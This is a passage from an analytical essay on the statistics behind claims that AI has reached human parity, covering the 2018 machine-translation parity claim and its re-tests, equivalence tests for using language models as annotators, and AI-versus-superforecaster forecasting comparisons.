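Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the recordings used to train the systems. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped their system. Its error rate was 5.9% on those 36 speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, had a similar gap, with error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%. The four new speakers were probably harder to understand, although four people are too few to rule out a modest advantage from the overlap.

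The system and the firm's transcribers also made different kinds of errors, despite their similar error rates. On CallHome, the system mistook a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgment such as "uh-huh" 45 times, while the transcribers did so five times. A speaker says "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to let the other person go on, so the mistake could mislead anyone using the transcript to follow the conversation.

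### A definition of parity that a weak test can satisfy

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, first defined parity intuitively, as a bilingual person judging a machine's translation equivalent in quality to a human one. They then restated this statistically as "no statistically significant difference" between the scores that people give the two sets of translations. The intuitive definition requires equivalence, but a test too weak to detect a real difference can satisfy the statistical one. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, remark in a footnote that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence.

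Microsoft took its sentences from the 2017 test set of WMT, the annual machine translation conference and competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a translation that Microsoft had commissioned from professionals averaged 68.5. The choice of human translation mattered here too. WMT's own human reference translation scored only 62.1, so the system would have been clearly superior to it.

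Hassan and colleagues took more care than most researchers who claim parity. They repeated the comparison three times on one sample of sentences, ran it on three more samples, and published the data. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects, and that parity didn't mean the translations had no errors.

Hassan and colleagues' analysis made a tie more likely than necessary. The raters had scored every system on the same sentences, but the rank test treated the scores as unpaired. The headline figures also pool only the three rounds of rating that used the same sample. On each of the three other samples, the professional translation had a higher standardised score than every Microsoft system, though never significantly. The team chose not to pool different samples because this might distort the standardisation of raters' scores. That is a fair concern,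 but repeating the test on the same sentences couldn't show whether the tie would hold on others.

### Text that had already been translated

Only half of the test sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT's organisers had translated the other half from English news so that they could use one test set for both directions. For that half, Microsoft's system was translating English sentences back into English.

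Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, expected source sentences that were themselves translations to be easier for the machine to translate, because translators tend to simplify. They found that the vocabulary of the Chinese originals was 13% more varied than that of the translated sentences. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, then split Microsoft's ratings by the language in which each sentence was first written.

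| Original language | Distinct sentences | Professional translation | Microsoft's best system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 | −2.8 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 | +3.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 | +0.5 |

The overall tie averages two opposite results, as with the hypothetical AI that beat trainees and trailed specialists. The system was significantly better than the professionals on the English originals. It was worse on the Chinese originals, but with 92 sentences the difference was not significant. The Chinese originals are the relevant test for anyone who wants to read Chinese news in English.

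Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, also found that people give machines inflated scores when the source text is itself a translation. An earlier version of the power paper, *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019), found that systems in the 2017 and 2018 competitions scored higher on such text in every language pair. The average difference was 1.7 points for Russian to English and 18 for English to Latvian. WMT stopped using translated source text in 2019.

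### Single sentences or whole articles

Läubli and colleagues used only Chinese originals and recruited professional translators with at least three years' experience. The translators chose between Microsoft's machine translation and the professional one without knowing which was which, judging either single sentences in random order or whole articles. Some saw the Chinese and chose the more accurate translation, and others saw only the English and chose the better-written one.

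| Question | Text judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except accuracy on single sentences (p = 0.24), the condition closest to Microsoft's test.

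A significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences don't by themselves show that context mattered, because the two results could still be close. Comparing them directly is more convincing. Leaving out ties, the human translation won 46% of the accuracy judgments on sentences and 58% of those on articles, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01 if the judgments were independent. They weren't entirely, because more than one translator judged each text, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value suggests.

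*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft's system translated the name of a Hong Kong event as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only one of those sentences may not notice anything wrong. The system translated each sentence separately, while human translators use the rest of the article, so a test on isolated sentences hides much of what people do better.

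### Professional translators and other bilingual raters

Toral and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank translations of the same Chinese originals. The raters worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly higher than the output of Microsoft's system. The bilingual researchers also ranked the human translation higher, but the gap was about a third as large and not significant.

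Toral and colleagues suggest that people without translation training overlook subtle mistakes. If so, their ratings make two translations look more alike, as the noisy scoring described earlier does. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.25 against 0.13. Graham and colleagues criticise the study because both figures are low. They also object that its ranking method, TrueSkill, was built to rank systems from as few judgments as possible, so its results may not match those of a standard significance test.

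### How many translations a parity claim needs

Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings per system. Graham and colleagues found that, without quality-control items, these were 1,629 ratings of only 181 distinct sentences, with each translation scored nine times. Repeated ratings measure performance on those 181 sentences more precisely but give no information about how the system handles others, so Graham and colleagues want researchers to count distinct translations as the sample size. Counting ratings instead makes a test too likely to find a difference, which works against a parity claim based on finding none. But it also makes a study's statistical power look higher than it is, and in an equivalence test it would make a false finding of parity more likely.

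Their power calculations use an *effect size*, the probability that a translation from one side scores lower than one from the other, so 0.5 means no difference. The table gives the chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold.

| Distinct translations per side | Effect size 0.44 | Effect size 0.47 | Effect size 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| 385 | 82% | 30% | 8% |
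| 1,485 | Over 99% | 81% | 16% |

On texts originally written in Chinese, the effect size for the professional translation against one of Microsoft's systems was 0.435. Interpolating in Graham and colleagues' full table suggests that a test on 92 sentences would have only about a one in three chance of detecting this difference. They recommend at least 385 distinct translations, which gives about 80% power.

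Graham and colleagues then re-ran the comparison on Chinese originals with crowd workers, who rated sentences in the order they appeared in the article. With about 900 translations from each side, the professional translation scored 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference. The workers also rated whole articles, and the scores were 78.9 and 76.0, but that difference was not significant because there were only about 110 articles on each side. Under Microsoft's definition, the system had reached parity on articles but not on sentences, although the gaps were similar, at 2.9 and 3.8 points. Graham and colleagues rightly reject the tie on articles as a product of the small sample.

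The threshold of 385 translations is still not enough to support a parity claim. Schuirmann showed that claiming parity when a test with 80% power finds no difference can favour imprecise studies. The number needed also depends on the gap researchers want to detect, and an effect size of 0.47 would require nearly 1,500 translations. The correct test is for non-inferiority, and it would need no more data. If researchers set an effect size of 0.44 as the acceptable limit, 385 translations from each side would give about an 82% chance of showing non-inferiority for a machine exactly as good as the translators.

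### What the re-tests isolate

Each re-test changed one main feature of the comparison, but none held everything else constant.

| Feature changed | Comparison | What stayed the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Commercial firm and IBM's transcribers | Recordings and scoring | How much of each conversation people heard |
| Test items | Chinese and English originals | Raters and rating scale | Topics and difficulty of the articles |
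| Unit judged | Sentences and articles | Question, type of rater and source of the texts | Some of the individual raters |
| Rater expertise | Professionals and bilingual researchers | Sentences and translations | Native language: all the researchers were Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker |
| Power | About 900 sentences and 110 articles | Crowd workers and translation systems | Whether workers rated a sentence or an article |

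The evidence is weakest for the effect of rater expertise. Professional translators found no significant difference in accuracy when they judged isolated sentences, but crowd workers found one when they had context and enough Chinese originals. Expertise may make the gap easier to see, but in these studies it was neither sufficient nor necessary to detect it.

Graham and colleagues tested only the system behind the 2018 claim, so they warn against concluding that machines in general fall short of translators. Unlike current language models, that system couldn't use the rest of an article when translating a sentence. A parity claim for a current model needs its own comparison with professional translators, using whole texts originally written in the source language and a margin set beforehand.

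## Tests for replacing human annotators with a language model

In the translation studies, people judged machine translations. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge, to label political texts, grade essays or rate other models' answers. This work used to go to *annotators*, people who label items one by one. Many of these tasks have no biopsy or later event to supply a correct answer, so researchers check whether the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

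### The older rule for scoring essays

Testing companies faced this problem before language models existed, because they wanted software to replace one of the two people who grade each essay. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out widely used limits. It measures agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and which penalises a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. Agreement between the software and a person must be at least 0.70 and at most 0.10 below the agreement between two people. The software's average score must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

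The 0.10 limit works like a margin, but the rule compares it with an estimate and makes no allowance for chance error. This matters in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to patients' questions about their eyes. A senior ophthalmologist, a resident and a language model rated a sample of 640 answers. On completeness, the two doctors agreed with a kappa of 0.572, and the model and the resident with a kappa of 0.471. The shortfall of 0.101 is just over the limit, but with a weighted kappa it is 0.075, which is within the limit. Each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so the data can't show whether the model meets the limit.

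On accuracy, the model agreed with the ophthalmologist (0.788) and the resident (0.745) more closely than the two doctors agreed with each other (0.664). This could happen even if the model is no better a judge than they are, because both doctors' random errors lower their agreement with each other, while a model that makes few random errors loses agreement mainly through the errors of the doctor it is compared with.

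The 0.70 floor keeps software from passing just because careless graders agree poorly with each other. If two people agree at only 0.45, software that agrees with them at 0.36 is within the 0.10 limit but fails the floor. More recent tests add the significance testing that the essay rule lacks, but they have no such floor for the model.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. Researchers set aside each annotator in turn and check whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the remaining annotators.

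For a task with categories, the score of a label is the share of the remaining annotators who chose it. From the scores on all items, the researchers calculate two shares:

- M, the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person
- H, the share of items on which the person scores at least as high as the model

The null hypothesis is M ≤ H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the money and effort that the model saves. The test statistic is

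t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is H − M, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. If t is far enough below zero, the model "wins" against that annotator. The *winning rate* is the share of annotators it wins against, and the model passes if the rate is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts.

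A "win" is a finding of non-inferiority at a margin of ε, so a model can win against a person who did better. Ties count towards both M and H, so d is the share of items on which the person was closer to the other annotators minus the share on which the model was. Suppose an expert is closer on 20 items out of 100, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 70. Then H is 0.9, M is 0.8 and d is 0.1. Before any correction for multiple tests, the model wins with the ε used for experts (p is about 0.034) but not with the ε used for crowd workers (p is 0.5).

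### How the correction can decide the result

Because a model has to win against only half the annotators, Calderon and colleagues correct the p-values. They use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure because the tests depend on one another: each annotator's labels help to determine the others' scores. It works like the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but has a stricter limit for the p-value at rank i out of m:

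(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

With three annotators, the sum is about 1.83. The table shows what happens if the three tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.024 and 0.20.

| Annotator | p-value | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.05, wins | 0.0167, wins | 0.0091, doesn't win |
| B | 0.024 | 0.05, wins | 0.0333, wins | 0.0182, doesn't win |
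| C | 0.20 | 0.05, doesn't win | 0.05, doesn't win | 0.0273, doesn't win |
| Winning rate | | 0.67, passes | 0.67, passes | 0, fails |

The model beats two of the three annotators and passes without a correction, but it beats none with the recommended correction. It would pass with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so researchers need to specify the correction before they see the p-values.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o generation. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. This result reflects the best of many attempts, and no model passed with a plain prompt on two of the datasets. A pass on a whole dataset can also hide a failure on part of it. On a dataset where students rated five features of skin lesions, every model passed on the colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular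 borders.

### Swapping the model into the group

Researchers can also replace one person's labels with the model's and see whether the group's agreement changes. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* cites a 2025 study of clinical summaries that did this and found that the model "did not significantly alter" the reliability of the ratings. That finding doesn't establish that the reliability stayed the same.

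He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, turned the idea into an equivalence test. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It uses the same scale as kappa and can handle many annotators who each skip some items. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items with replacement, a technique called *bootstrapping*, and calculate α for the all-human group.
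2. On the same sample, replace each person in turn with the model and calculate α again.
3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 300, and average the values of α with and without the model.
4. Use TOST to check whether the two averages differ by less than the margin.

He et al. set the margin by splitting the annotators into two groups that label the same items, taking the gap between the groups' values of α, and multiplying it by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. A margin based on one such gap depends heavily on chance. If the two groups happen to agree equally well, the margin is zero, and even a model that behaves exactly like a person can't pass. If one group is much more careless than the other, the margin is wide.

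He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 films from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and on 100 statements about COVID-19 whose truthfulness crowd workers had rated. The table gives average results over ten runs, with the larger of the two TOST p-values.

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| α, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α, with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
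| α, with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films but failed on truthfulness, and He and colleagues attribute the failure to the knowledge and political judgment that fact-checking requires. There may be a different explanation, because the last row shows that random labels came closer to passing on truthfulness than the model did. The workers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, so random labels could do little to reduce their agreement. The group was also large, with 43 people. He and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of replacing one person is inversely proportional to the size of the group, but their margin stays the same whatever the size.

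The t-tests also appear to treat the number of bootstrap samples as the sample size. If so, going from 50 bootstrap samples to 300 makes the standard error about 2.4 times smaller without any new labels. On the film ratings, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of bootstrap samples rose. The spread of the bootstrap values already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

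### Resampled panels

Both tests need the same people to label many of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and some datasets don't record who labelled what. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs only at least three human labels per item. Its team includes all three designers of the alternative annotator test.

For every item in a bootstrap sample, AltRA-Test draws a panel of three human labels at random, then makes a copy of the panel with one label replaced by the model's. Let R be the value of α for the human panels and R* its value for the mixed panels. The margin is

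margin = 0.1 × (1 − R)

so the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For panels of k labels, researchers multiply the margin by 3/k, because one replacement matters less in a larger panel. They calculate R* − R + margin in each of several hundred bootstrap samples, and the model passes if the 5th percentile of these values is above zero. Drawing more bootstrap samples makes the percentile more precise but doesn't make the test easier to pass.

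Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data in which they knew the correct labels and could make the model more or less error-prone than the people. With 200 items, four possible labels and six annotators, models better than the people passed 98% of the time, and worse ones about 1% of the time. With 100 items, better models passed 88% of the time. When the tests were compared at the same rate of passing worse models, AltRA-Test passed more of the better ones than either older test. AltRA-Test was weaker on yes-or-no tasks, where better models passed 82% of the time with 200 items. Models only slightly worse than unreliable people passed somewhat more often than other worse models, about 8% of the time.

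One of the real datasets, CIFAR-10H, has correct answers because its items are pictures of known objects. People averaged 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for the test on a task where people agree closely (R was 0.88), but little evidence for it on tasks where people disagree widely.

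### What 71 passes out of 201 show

Omar and colleagues then ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, 71 pairs (35%) passed. When a pair counted as passing if any of up to five prompting methods worked, 95 (47%) passed.

The 201 tests include no correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who wants to use one model on one dataset doesn't need one, but a claim about how often models can replace people must account for passes that occur by chance. If the model in every test were worse than people by exactly the margin, about ten would still pass. Choosing the best prompt for each model adds more chance passes, and the mathematical guarantee behind AltRA-Test assumes that researchers chose the prompt without using the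 test items.

A fairer summary uses one method for every model. The highest total for any single method was 83 passes (41%), from the majority vote of three prompts. The 95 passes are therefore best read as an upper estimate for these models, which didn't include the strongest ones available by late 2026.

The dataset mattered more than the prompt. All 11 text models passed on star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments. On the nine datasets where researchers could run both AltRA-Test and the older alternative annotator test (with ε at 0.1), the two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine models and the older test passed none. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test passed four and the older test passed nine. Nobody knows the right answers for these datasets, so the disagreements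 don't show which test is better, but a researcher could choose the test that gives the verdict they prefer.

### Margins that grow with cost and with noise

The allowance ε in the alternative annotator test is largest for experts. Calderon and colleagues argue that experts are expensive and sometimes impossible to recruit, so a model that replaces them saves more. They also argue that experts are reliable enough to justify a larger allowance, and recommend a smaller one when annotators disagree a lot.

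Replacing experts does save money, but researchers usually hire them because mistakes on the task can do serious harm. A doctor who labels scans costs more than a crowd worker who labels film reviews, and a wrong label on a scan can do more harm. With an ε of 0.2, the expert may be closer than the model to the other experts' answers on up to 20 more items in every hundred than the model is closer on. Calderon and colleagues accept that the harm from mistakes should influence ε and say that any value can be valid if researchers justify it, but many researchers will probably use the three default values.

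Calderon and colleagues chose the default values of ε partly from their results. The models they examined passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. The recommended values lie in between, where the test can distinguish between models. That is a reasonable way to make a test informative, but it doesn't show how much loss of quality a study can tolerate.

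AltRA-Test has no separate allowance for experts. Its margin widens whenever people disagree more, whether because the task is subjective or because the annotators are careless. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the model, so if the model uses each label about as often as people do, R* − R is two-thirds of the gap between the model's agreement with a single person and two people's agreement with each other. The test therefore allows model-human agreement to be up to 0.15 × (1 − R) lower than human-human agreement. The last column applies the essay-scoring limits, which use a different measure of agreement on a similar scale.

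| Agreement among people (R) | AltRA margin | Lowest model-human agreement inside the AltRA margin | Lowest under the essay rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.540 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.195 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | −0.035 | 0.70 |

AltRA-Test is stricter than the essay rule when people agree closely with each other, and far more lenient when they agree little. In the bottom row, the margin is wide enough to include a model whose agreement with people is below chance.

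Omar and colleagues tested this weakness with a simulated model that labelled at random. It never passed when agreement among people was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. These rates partly reflect the size of the simulated study. By the calculation above, random labels are inside the margin whenever R is below about 0.13, so they would pass more often in that range if the study were much larger.

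They reply that the test measures only whether a model can replace people, not whether people's labels are worth having. If people label almost at random, a random model can replace them. They advise researchers to use the test only when R is at least 0.2 and to report R beside every verdict. This rules out random labels, but the table shows that when R is 0.2, a model can still fall within the margin with less than half the agreement that people have. Their count of passes also includes datasets below this threshold, which they say they report for completeness. Of the 201 pairs, 39 come from five datasets with R between 0.01 and 0.12. On one of these, where people rated the quality of synthetic speech and R was 0.05, all seven audio models passed with their best prompts.

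Careless annotators can hurt or help a model in the alternative annotator test. They add noise to the comparison, which makes it harder for the model to win. But when a task has many categories, the annotator and the model often both disagree with everyone else, and each such tie helps the model. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could recruit weak annotators to help a model pass. They ask researchers to describe the annotators, report how well they agree and publish their labels. When agreement is low, they recommend an ε below 0.1 and more items.

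Ties also cause trouble when one label dominates. In a dataset of summaries, annotators gave 89% of the items the top score for factual consistency. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top score would pass, because it would tie on at least 89% of items. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed on consistency partly because its scores were about as lopsided as the human ones. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. Researchers could also run the test on a program that gives every item the same label, and distrust the test if the program passes.

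### When more agreement is a fault

A non-inferiority test accepts a model that raises agreement. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher on panels that included the model than on those without it. Higher agreement is an advantage when researchers need one label per item, for instance to train a classifier, and the differences between annotators are mostly mistakes.

For other purposes, the differences between annotators are useful information. When people label hate speech, for example, the one person who recognises an insult may belong to the group it targets. A model that always gives the majority's answer would raise agreement but erase that person's view. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, such a model gets the best possible score on the alternative annotator test. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to items that a minority flagged,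 or to annotators from the groups concerned.

Equivalence is the better standard here, because a model should fail if it makes the labels either more or less consistent than people's. He and colleagues' test checks for equivalence, and Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of their test. In simulations of that version, with the margin raised from 10% to 12.5% of disagreement, a model exactly as reliable as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Failing this test with 100 items is therefore almost no evidence that a model's reliability differs from people's.

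Equivalence in agreement doesn't guarantee that a model represents a minority, because the model could disagree with the majority as often as people do but on the wrong items. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. When the large group dominated, a model that followed the small group rarely passed, even if it made fewer mistakes than the people.

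They therefore suggest testing each group separately. In the dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, 123 people had labelled every item, and the researchers divided them into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all 123 people, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three narrowly failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, which is a reason to collect more labels from that group but does not yet prove that the models misrepresent it. As with co-primary endpoints, adding groups makes a good model less likely to pass every test.

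### Mistakes that people and models share

All three tests treat people's labels as the standard, so none of them can detect a mistake that the people and the model both make. Suppose three annotators read 100 posts and all take the same 15 sarcastic posts literally. A model that makes the same mistake ties with them on those posts, but a model that recognises the sarcasm disagrees with all three people on all 15. If the second model ties on everything else, d is 0.15 and p is about 0.08 even with the allowance for experts, so the more accurate model fails against every annotator.

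Omar and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulation where people tended to choose the same wrong label. Models that were better than people passed every time if they shared this tendency and 91% of the time if they didn't. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so shared mistakes are likely to be common.

The remedy is a standard from outside the group, such as the three-dimensional dental scans that revealed lesions human readers had missed on X-rays. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for researchers who have a single trusted expert. It scores the model and less qualified annotators by how often each matches the expert. The result then depends on the expert being right and on the annotators being skilled enough that outperforming them is meaningful.

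### Clinicians in Rwanda and judges of research proposals

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ratings by language models and by clinicians in a case where expert labels are expensive. Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience, recruited from a district hospital in Rwanda to represent clinical judgment in frontline care, rated a random sample of 524 AI answers to health questions. They earned about $9.17 per rating, so rating every answer in the sample once cost about $4,800. Rating all 5,422 answers in the full set once would cost about $50,000. An allowance such as ε is supposed to reflect a trade-off between such savings and extra mistakes, and researchers can use these figures to make that trade-off explicit.

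A parity claim from this study would apply to general practitioners in Rwandan frontline care, not to specialists or doctors elsewhere. The clinicians rated 416 answers in English and only 108 in Kinyarwanda, so an overall pass could hide a failure in Kinyarwanda. If a model and a clinician were equally accurate in Kinyarwanda, but one was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the answers, the interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 8 points on each side, which is too wide to support a 5-point margin.

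Research judgment is even harder to label. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If the human figure is exact, the model is between 7 and 27 points worse than people, so it has not reached parity, but its deficit could still be less than 10 points.

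The comparison with guessing is less favourable to the model. A coin flip would match the experts half the time, so the experts' advantage over guessing is 27 points. The interval for the model's advantage only just reaches zero. The model was also the best of several, so luck may have raised its score. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it. On 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing, so small differences between models on this test mean little. If a model and people were both 77% accurate and made independent mistakes, a study would need about 370 pairs for a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority at a margin of 10 points.

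## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and people

In the annotation studies, researchers had to decide whose labels to trust. Forecasting avoids this problem because the actual outcome is the reference standard. Researchers ask an AI and a group of people how likely an event is, such as an interest rate cut by December, and wait to see whether it happens. If the question is about the future, the answer can't be in the AI's training data.

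An AI tested on events that have already happened may have access to the outcomes. Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, reviewed several claims that AI had matched top forecasters and distrusts them because they rest on such tests. In one of these tests, an AI system had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd. The system scored 0.0999 before a statistical adjustment that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and articles it retrieved may have revealed some outcomes.

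Outcomes are also a noisy standard. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, but the worse forecaster scores better on the 30% of questions where the event doesn't happen. An ordinary significance test would need about 660 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 questions the chance is about one in five, so the test would probably show no significant difference even though the forecasters disagree by 10 percentage points on every question.

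### Twelve models and a crowd of 925

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested whether a group of language models could match a crowd of people. They put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, within 48 hours of each question opening. They asked each model three times and, for each question, compared the median of all the models' answers with the median forecast of the people in the tournament. In the tournament, 925 people made at least one forecast, but the researchers recorded the human medians within the first days of each question, so each median probably came from far fewer people.

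The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the people's had 0.19 (p = 0.85). To test for parity, Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test that they hadn't pre-registered, with a margin of half a standard deviation. The result was significant (the larger of the test's two p-values was 0.040). They concluded that the models were as accurate as the people within these bounds, but noted that the bounds were "quite wide".

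The study's margin of half a standard deviation was 0.081 Brier points. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the people, so a program that did this would fall within the margin. Regulators' method for setting M1 would justify no margin at all. The 95% interval for the crowd's advantage over the 50% rule runs from about −0.01 to +0.13, so the results on 31 questions don't establish that the people beat that rule.

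The result also depended on the error rate. With a 90% interval, the models could be up to 0.077 worse than the people, which is just inside the margin, but with a 95% interval they could be up to 0.090 worse, which is outside it. Schoenegger and colleagues analysed the two sets of scores as if they came from different questions, which usually widens the interval. A paired analysis might have put the result further inside the margin, but the margin itself would have been just as hard to defend.

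The next table shows what narrower margins would require. It assumes a paired analysis, two equally accurate forecasters, a 5% error rate in each one-sided test and 80% power. It also assumes that the question-by-question differences vary about as much as the scores themselves.

| Margin in standard deviations | Margin in Brier points | Share of the crowd's 0.06 advantage | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
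| 0.5 | 0.081 | 135% | 34 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 54% | 214 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 27% | 856 |

A test with a margin that preserves about half of the crowd's advantage would need roughly seven times as many questions as the study had. Even with the wide margin, the unpaired test had only about a one-in-four chance of showing equivalence if the two crowds were exactly equal.

The two crowds also forecast differently despite their similar average scores. The models' forecasts averaged 57%, although only 45% of the events happened, and Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Taking a median can't remove a bias that most of the models share. The models' scores also varied less from question to question (a standard deviation of 0.12, against 0.19 for people), as expected when forecasts stay closer to 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both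 crowds, but it was the best of 12 models on 31 questions, so part of its lead may be luck. These models are long out of date, and the study is mainly useful as a warning about setting margins in standard deviations.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. It generates its *dataset questions* automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes its *market questions* from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

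The institute tested the null hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the best system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The institute set no equivalence or non-inferiority margin, so the evidence for parity is the lack of a statistically significant difference. A p-value of 0.14 means that the DeepMind system was roughly one standard error behind the superforecasters, so the 95% interval would extend to a deficit nearly three times the observed one.

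The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also cautioned that the results may change as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which the institute considered more consistent with parity than with AI being better. But overlapping intervals are also consistent with AI being somewhat worse.

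Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected eight days later. Its *Not So Fast* says the human baseline came from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The company also objected that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly test access to data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute concedes that the baseline is old. The objection about teamwork is fair if the claim is that AI matches superforecasters at their best, but it matters less if the claim is only about the median of people working separately, which is what ForecastBench measured.

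Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that developers enter new AI systems every two weeks. One superforecaster pointed out that, with enough attempts, one of these systems will beat the human score by chance. This is the same selection problem as picking the best prompt after seeing the scores, and it applies to Cassi's system, which drew attention because it ranked first.

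The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. A new round would remove the two-year gap, but it would settle the question of parity only if the institute set a margin beforehand and collected enough human forecasts to test it.

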